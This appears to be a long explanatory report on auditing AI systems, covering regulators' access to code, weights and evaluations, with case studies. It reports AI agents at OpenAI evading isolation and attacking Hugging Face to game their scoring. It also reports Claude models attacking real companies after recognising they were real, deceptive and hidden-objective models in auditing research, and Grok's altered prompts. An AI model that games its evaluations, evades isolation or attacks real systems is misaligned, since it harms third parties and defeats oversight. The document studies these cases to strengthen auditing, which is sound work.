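
A failure at another firm suggests that even routine access might not have revealed the problem. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a stock trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and forgotten the eighth, where an old function started sending orders by mistake. An inspector who read the approved code would have seen the version on the seven updated servers, not the one that caused the losses.

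### Trade agreements that restrict demands for code

Software companies worry that governments will demand their source code before letting them into a market, and then pass it to local competitors. China was the usual example in the 2010s. Trade negotiators responded with clauses that forbid governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, includes such a clause for mass-market software.

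The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, also protects algorithms expressed in the code. Regulators and courts may still require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

If Canada wanted to regulate lending software from the United States, it could ask for the code after complaints about one lender, because that would be a specific investigation. It would have a weaker case for requiring every American firm to deposit its code before selling a lending program, even though such a rule might catch errors before they led to anyone being denied a loan. The clause does not mention weights, so it is unclear whether Canada could require a deposit of weight files.

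Consumer and digital rights groups object that negotiators wrote these clauses before most governments had decided how to regulate AI. Defenders of the clauses answer that the exceptions leave room for any regulator with a legitimate reason to demand code. Article 74(13) of the AI Act would easily meet the North American exception if that exception applied, because an authority must give reasons for requesting a particular system's code. The dispute is about standing duties to disclose code before anything has gone wrong.

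The United States was the main promoter of such clauses until October 2023, when its trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew support for them in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. Her office wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Business groups and some members of Congress complained that this left American firms exposed to foreign demands. The text that most participants settled on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

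The United States has since changed course again. Its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia bars that country from making American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The EU still agrees to such clauses, but with wide exceptions. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025 and in force since February 2026, lets regulators, courts and bodies that assess products obtain code to check compliance with the law.

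### China's filings and the American bills

China requires companies to report on their algorithms but does not routinely ask for the code. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. It must state the algorithm's type and use, and supply its own report on the risks. The administration published the first 30 entries in August 2022. These briefly describe each algorithm, while the fuller reports stay with the government.

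The authorities can also inspect a service, and the company must then provide technical support and data. Companies that offer chatbots to the public face a further assessment based largely on test results. Under guidance from 2024, they should test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of its answers should be acceptable. The criteria are partly political, so a model can fail for answering candidly. Still, testing a language model's answers is a better way to check its behaviour than requiring the company to file its source code.

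No federal law gives an American regulator general access to AI developers' code. The closest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, supply material that could include code, training data and weights. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

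Newer proposals focus on evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would pressure developers to share evidence because those that withheld it could not launch their models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Congress has passed none of these bills.

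The EU is considering something similar to the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and on 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as long assessments by independent outsiders with employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents.

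### Can regulators keep the code secret?

The kind of damage a leak would do depends on the system. A trading firm's code may reveal its strategy. For a language model, leaked weights are the greater danger, since anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the whole product. The bank would lose little if a rival learned its five weights, though some applicants might start hiding their moves.

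Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may request only what they strictly need, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models have similar duties. Before appointing one, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who lacks independence.

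The best way to protect the material is often to leave it where it is. Courts in American patent cases commonly let the other side's experts read code only on a computer with no internet connection, and limit how many pages they can print. The implementing regulation would allow a similar arrangement, because the Commission can ask for access to the provider's infrastructure instead of a copy of the weights. If the Commission switches off the provider's logging, it should keep its own record of what the evaluators did so that a leak can be traced.

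Britain tried long-term inspection on company premises with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-run centre in Banbury examined the source code of equipment used in British networks, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw their work. Huawei kept control of the code, and the reviewers found serious defects. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the library in which Heartbleed had gone unnoticed. But in 2019 the board reported that the reviewers still could not confirm that Huawei had built the software on those networks from the code they had read.

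Confidentiality also prevents the public from checking the regulator's work. The Commission's workshop will discuss what embedded evaluators may publish and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact a report. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can already disclose a business secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must give the company a week to object, and can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision.

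## What access do auditors need besides code?

A regulator that can demand any kind of access must decide what to ask for, and a private auditor must negotiate with the company for access. Source code is only one option. When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that auditors who can test only inputs and outputs will miss serious faults, and that auditors also need to examine the inside of the model and how its developer built it.

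### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so the auditor can read its weights and its activations (the numbers its layers compute while handling an input) and can fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, documentation, internal test results and source code.

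| Access | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Black-box | That the system fails on particular inputs, and how often it fails on a chosen set |
| Grey-box | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | What the model could do after further training, and often where inside it a fault arises |
| Outside-the-box | How the fault came about, what the developer knew and how it responded |

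These differences matter a great deal for a language model, but hardly at all for the hypothetical bank's model, which is simple enough for the financial supervisor to work out with five queries.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists who typically gets which access. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors usually have grey-box access, and regulators have either. Independent researchers, campaigners and ordinary users have only black-box access, although they tend to have the least reason to protect the company.

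### The case against testing only from outside

Casper and colleagues first point out that a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of ordinary tests without triggering the fault. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search for dangerous prompts much more efficiently. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, by first developing them on open models.

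Black-box tests can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

Fine-tuning access lets auditors find out what a thief could do with a model's stolen weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor limited to prompts would see mostly refusals and might conclude that the model was unable to fulfill the requests.

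Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can also support reassuring conclusions. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Black-box tests could find examples of this, but finding none would prove little. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's stated politics would be much better evidence that the model doesn't do this. The auditor would still have to argue that a better method of reading the activations would find nothing either, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

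Training data and records of how a model was developed help auditors decide where to look. If a company paid a narrow group of people to rate its model's answers, an auditor who knew this could test for that group's biases. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Internal test reports can show whether a developer knew about a fault before release, which is often what a court or regulator wants to establish. Source code has a smaller role. It mostly saves auditors time, since they can adapt the developer's fine-tuning programs instead of spending weeks writing and adjusting their own.

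Several of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. But the technical argument doesn't depend on their motives, because anyone can repeat the experiments it cites on open models. The argument shows that some faults can't be detected from outside the model, but it doesn't show how much access a particular audit needs.

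### Which evidence supports which claim?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit. They base this on what each kind of evidence can prove about the system people actually use.

Auditors can find signs of a problem in training data, such as a dataset with few women. But developers can train very different models on the same data, so auditors cannot tell from the data how a particular model behaves. The training procedure has the same limitation, though auditors can use it to spot a questionable choice early. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and a whistleblower made this finding public in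 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify it, but could not have calculated how much misinformation it would promote.

Cen and Alur use the term "model skeleton" for the type of model and the way a system's parts fit together, without the weights. They put X's published feed code in this category. Readers could learn from the code that the feed took about half its posts from accounts the user follows, and could compare such facts with the company's statements. But they could not verify how the feed would treat a given post.

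Auditors need access to the trained model because only the model itself provides direct evidence of how it behaves. Black-box access, which lets auditors query the model without seeing its internals, exposes few trade secrets. Auditors can also reuse the same test when a developer changes the model's design, so they can test many companies' systems cheaply and repeatedly.

The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need more than these tests. They put more weight on cost and on having one standard test for everyone, while Casper and colleagues put more on the faults such a test would miss. The cheap standard test seems the better place to start for a hiring tool that thousands of employers use, but it is a poor basis for declaring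 that a language model cannot help someone build a weapon.

The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor tests the deployed version and the company does not treat the auditor's queries differently. Cen and Alur list ensuring this as an unsolved problem, so they go too far when they write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful.

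### Who has to prove what?

How much access an auditor needs also depends on who has to prove the case. Cen and Alur explain this by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If g measures how far a system exceeds a legal limit, the two possible presumptions are:

- compliance: g ≤ 0, so the auditor has to prove a breach;
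- non-compliance: g > 0, so the company has to prove that it meets the standard.

Suppose a law allows a bank to approve men at most 5 percentage points more often than women. An auditor checks 100 past applications from each group and finds that the bank approved 70% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 6.7 points. If the auditor presumes compliance and accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation, proving a breach takes a measured gap of about 5 + 1.645 × 6.7 = 16 points, so the bank passes.

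With 1,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the threshold to about 8.5. The same 10-point gap now proves a breach, so the bank benefits from handing over as little data as possible.

If the auditor presumes non-compliance, a bank that treats both groups equally would want to provide more data rather than less. With 1,000 applications from each group, the bank passes if the measured gap is below about 1.5 points, but with 100 from each, it passes only if it approved women about 6 points more often than men.

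New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, shows why audit rules need to state whether auditors should presume that a tool is fair or unfair. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. Its rules call for enough data to give a "statistically significant" result but do not specify the presumption. Cen and Alur point out that a test can give statistically significant grounds for rejecting a presumption but never for confirming one. If an auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, the audit therefore cannot confirm this with a statistically significant result, however much data the employer supplies.

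### Testing how much access helps

Until recently, this debate relied mostly on arguments and individual examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access directly by running three simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access to the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Each auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to perform the audit, and they measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times to account for chance.

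The first audit measured fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, with different degrees of bias between two groups. The probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for each group, using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. It received either the predictions alone or the predictions plus the raw score behind each one and the activations of up to three hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

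The second audit looked for falsified answers. For example, the supervisor might ask the bank's program about an applicant who has moved four times, and the bank might secretly run it on someone who has never moved and report that answer. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 other small classifiers, choosing substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but were otherwise hard to distinguish from the real ones.

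In the third, the probe had to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and some had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model with such instructions gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

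For falsified answers and lies, the score is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen dishonest answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Cut the error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Cut the error by 4 to 10 points with the larger probes | Cut the error by 2 to 10 points |
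| Falsified answers | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | First hidden layer added 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

Access to more than the model's outputs made little difference to the fairness audit, because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs. The number of queries limited the audit. A company that refuses to reveal its model's activations could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and lose little of the audit's value.

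That bargain would fail for falsified answers. When the probe could see only the predictions, it did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how much data it had. "Approve" looks the same whether the bank ran the model on the right applicant or a substitute. The raw score and the activations helped because they contain traces of the input, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Still, an average of about 0.69 is far from proof that a particular answer is false. The simulated developer also handed over real activations from the substitute input, whereas a more determined developer could try to fabricate them.

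Lie detection fell between the two. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The benefits varied by model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, the only one where deeper layers continued to help much. A rule based on tests of Gemma would have given auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

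These high scores fell sharply when Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model's denial that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. Even with complete access to a model's activations, an auditor could have a lie detector that scores very well on the available test but fails on the lies that matter.

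The experiments are the best evidence so far that access requirements should depend on the question the auditor is asking. But the fairness and falsification tests used tiny models with five inputs, and the language models lied mostly on instruction. The auditors also could not fine-tune a model or read its training data, so the results are not evidence against Casper and colleagues' argument for those kinds of access.

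### Finding a hidden objective

An auditing game from 2025, which Goyal and colleagues cite, did include training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers during training, an objective the model would not readily reveal. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

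This result supports Casper and colleagues, since the model's ordinary answers gave the fourth team too little information. But one team's failure is weak evidence that API access could never have been enough. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor should insist on. This matters because a company that publishes a model's weights usually keeps the training data private.

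The teams also knew that there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide when to stop looking without knowing this, and finding nothing after a week could mean that the model is sound or that the auditor needed more time.

### Levels of assurance

If audits differ this much, readers of an audit report need to know what the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe a company is.

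| Level | Basis of the audit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | Best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers more company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
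| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Takes progressively less on trust, until at AAL-4 auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, auditors would have access to training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, and governance documents, as well as code and weights. They would also interview staff. The proposal covers companies as well as models because an audit of public products alone would miss harm that a model could cause before release, for example when a company uses it internally.

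Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and want its findings to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a chatbot might lapse when the provider replaces the model. Monitoring software could detect some of these changes, but it would need continuing access after the auditors had left.

AAL-4 is very demanding. To rule out deception, auditors would need proof that the model they examined is the one the company runs, and none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered a way to check this. Proving that a company had handed over every relevant document would also be hard. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make the higher levels possible. Many of them work for organisations that audit AI companies or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the field's growth,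 but they also propose independent bodies to check auditors' work.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outside auditors could obtain after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

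OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for predicting another incident: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked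 and whether its planned remedies would be effective.

METR received over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them itself. It also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model down after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

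The way OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered. It first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 roughly complete records of agents that had used the main message board, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good example of auditability because METR tested the completeness of the company's records instead of accepting them. However, the messages still came from OpenAI, and METR could not rule out that agents had altered some of them.

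METR would have learned little from the source code about why the agents joined the attack, but it could have used the code to test one of their beliefs. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they went to great lengths to get around this check. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never built the check. Anyone with the scoring program's code could have confirmed this quickly.

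METR had so much text to read in six days that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR reports that the analysis agents made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' point of view and could have misled it without its noticing. More time would have helped at least as much as more access. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

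OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It cited intellectual property for several of the cuts. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the public version could quote only 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the text failed to mention any important cuts. METR stated that the text mentioned all the important ones, so readers know roughly where information is missing, but not what it was.

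METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the investigation. Companies can also stop inviting investigators, and METR writes that this possibility influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on being invited.

### Evidence that only the auditor has seen

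Auditors cannot answer some company-wide questions by inspecting a single model or its code. To find out how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research, for example, an auditor would need internal data on how quickly successive models improve and how staff use them.

The developer might share this data but insist on keeping it out of the published report, because it could help other developers move faster. That would be a more serious reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since anyone worried about the speed of AI development has reason not to publish ways to increase it. But the redactions would also protect the developer's lead over its competitors, and outsiders could not judge how much of the material would help a rival. They would have to trust the auditor's reading of the evidence and the developer's decision about what to hide.

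The public would still get an estimate from someone other than the company, and that estimate could be very accurate. But other researchers could not repeat the analysis, so the estimate would be much weaker public evidence than a test on open weights.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for such cases, in which the auditor publishes a summary or a redacted report and gives the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redactions hid anything that changed the conclusion, but this would help the public only if the regulator were willing to object.

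### Who decides what auditors may publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The article relies on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, so its account is hard to check. However, OpenAI's right to redact METR's August report is a documented example of such control.

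The companies fear that findings could reveal trade secrets and that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, might take what they learn to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban on working at two companies seems reasonable and would place little burden on the auditors. Having staff watch could discourage employees from speaking frankly, especially if the person watching reports to the manager whose decisions the auditors are examining.

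Casper and colleagues argue that companies can reduce the risk of leaks without denying access. An auditor can run any analysis through an API that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. If these options are too restrictive, the auditor can work in a secure room at the company. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already bind financial auditors, who also handle sensitive information. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so departing employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do.

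These safeguards control what an auditor can take away, but they do not determine what the auditor may publish. Another Reuters source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. How a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR had learned about the main model's training.

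## Do AI systems behave as their documents say?

An auditor with good access can compare a company's documents with what its system does. Suppose the invented bank's published policy promises that a loan officer will review every refusal where the estimated risk is between 20% and 25%. The bank could break this promise in four ways:

- The rule is missing from the system. The ten-line scoring program prints "refuse" and stops, so no file ever reaches an officer.
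- The rule is present but switched off. Programmers have added the review step, but the setting that activates it is "false".
- The rule runs but does not achieve its purpose. The program sends every borderline file to an officer, who has ten seconds for each and confirms nearly all the refusals.
- The rule is only an instruction that a model may ignore. A language model handles the refusals, and its system prompt tells it to pass borderline cases to an officer. Usually it does.

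Someone who reads the source code can see whether the review step is missing, but they also need the configuration in use to see whether it is switched off. Hurried reviews show up only in records of outcomes, such as how often officers overturn a refusal. Someone has to test the language model repeatedly or read its logs to find out how often it skips the officer's review.

### A DNA program that discarded evidence

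The clearest case in which access to code exposed a gap between a system and its documents comes from New York City's crime laboratory. In 2010 the lab, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing DNA from more than one person, such as those from a gun that several people have handled. FST applied formulas that its designers had chosen, so its code, like BOSCO's, contained the rule it followed.

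Forensic scientists compare DNA at certain positions on the genome, called loci. FST used 15. At each locus a person has two alleles, or variants, one from each parent. FST calculated how well the alleles in a mixture fitted two hypotheses:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example that the defendant and one unknown person left the DNA, and Hd is the defence's, that two unknown people did. LR is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence's. The lab described ratios from 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, up to 100 as "moderate", up to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

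FST originally calculated a ratio for each of the 15 loci and multiplied the ratios together, but the version that the lab used in criminal cases sometimes left loci out. According to *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020), the program added up the frequencies of the alleles observed at a locus in each of four population groups, and ignored the locus if the total exceeded 0.97 in any group.

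Suppose, for example, that 14 loci give a combined ratio of 400 and the last gives 0.1, because the defendant's alleles fit badly there. The full result is 40, or "moderate" support. If FST drops the last locus, the result rises to 400, or "strong" support. Dropping a locus can also help a defendant: if the last locus had given 5, leaving it out would have lowered the result from 2,000 to 400. Dropping a locus usually helps people with rare alleles there, since a match on a rare allele is strong evidence against them, and often hurts people with common ones.

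The lab added the rule to fix a problem with FST's calculations. It had started using the program in April 2011 but soon took it offline because population frequencies sometimes added up to more than 100%, which should never happen. Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the lab, later stated in an affidavit that staff had re-coded parts of the program and run a "performance check" before using it in cases again that summer. According to ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, they did not tell the state commission that oversees forensic laboratories or repeat the full validation study. The commission had approved FST based on that study, which covered 439 mixtures.

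### How the function came to light

For more than five years the lab refused defence experts access to the code, even under a court's confidentiality order. That changed when Kevin Johnson was prosecuted for possessing two guns that police had found in his ex-girlfriend's apartment. FST had given ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled the source code relevant (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*) and ordered the lab to give it to the defence, which could not discuss it publicly.

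Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist who reviewed the code for the defence, found the function that discarded loci. The function contradicted the method the lab had described in sworn testimony and peer-reviewed articles. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the confidentiality order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. By then the lab had used FST in about 1,350 cases and had replaced it with a commercial program.

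Reading the code showed that FST could drop evidence, but not how often it did or how much difference it made. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) measured both in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running the published program with the evidence-dropping function on and then off. They used the mixtures from the lab's own validation study, for which the lab knew whose DNA was present. FST dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%).

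They compared all the mixtures with people who had contributed to them, and 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not.

| | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal category changed | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Function turned a correct result into a wrong one | 3 | 4 |
| Function turned a wrong result into a correct one | 1 | 5 |

The overall effect was modest, and Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the lab had meant to disadvantage defendants. But the changes were concentrated in the weaker results, where a report's wording may matter most to a jury. Among contributors whose ratio was between 0.001 and 1,000, the function changed the verbal category in 17.5% of comparisons, and defendants had no way of knowing whether it had done so in their own case.

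The lab maintained that its calculations were reliable, and Lien argued that it had not needed to report the change because the method was the same. The measurements make that hard to accept, since a change of method can move a result from "moderate" to "strong". Even if the new rule had been harmless, the commission and the courts had relied on a description that no longer matched the program.

Some developers of DNA software argue instead that faults in such programs come to light through testing and use, and that code review mainly helps to diagnose them afterwards. This is true of the original fault, which the lab's staff noticed once they were using FST. Outsiders could perhaps have discovered the repair through testing, by comparing FST's result with their own calculation for all 15 loci, but the lab had refused them both the working program and the code. In the end, they discovered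 the function by reading the code and measured its effect by testing.

Secrecy also affected how courts judged the science. Mark Dwyer, a New York judge who excluded FST evidence, wrote in *People v. Thompson* (2019) that scientists could hardly endorse a program they could not study fully. He acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of the state's trial judges who had considered the matter disagreed with him. Those judges had generally decided without knowing about the function. A 2021 New Jersey court decision cites the FST review in favour of giving defendants access to the code of DNA software. It also mentions a breathalyser in whose code outsiders found significant errors.

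### Isolated tests that were online

A documented protection can also be inactive because of a setting. Anthropic tests whether its models can break into computer systems, and it normally runs these tests on machines with no internet connection. In some tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online without either company knowing.

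Anthropic found out in July 2026, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. There were three incidents, each involving a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, and it carried on.
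- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

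Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports a fourth incident, which the first search missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused it in January 2026, and Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no further incidents of similar severity.

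The false statement about internet access did more harm than an ordinary error in a manual because it affected how the models interpreted what they found. A model told it is offline has reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. By September, it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

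An outsider with all the source code and weights of these models could not have detected the open connection, but a technician could have found it in a minute by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic lists measures that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. But not all such incidents involve a false description. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

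### What Grok's published prompts left out

A transparency measure can operate without achieving its purpose. On 14 May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on X, and Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

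Whoever changed the prompt in May had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised more checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

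On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company later said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code "upstream" of Grok, meaning code that runs earlier in the process. The update restored old instructions that xAI had retired, which stayed in effect for 16 hours.

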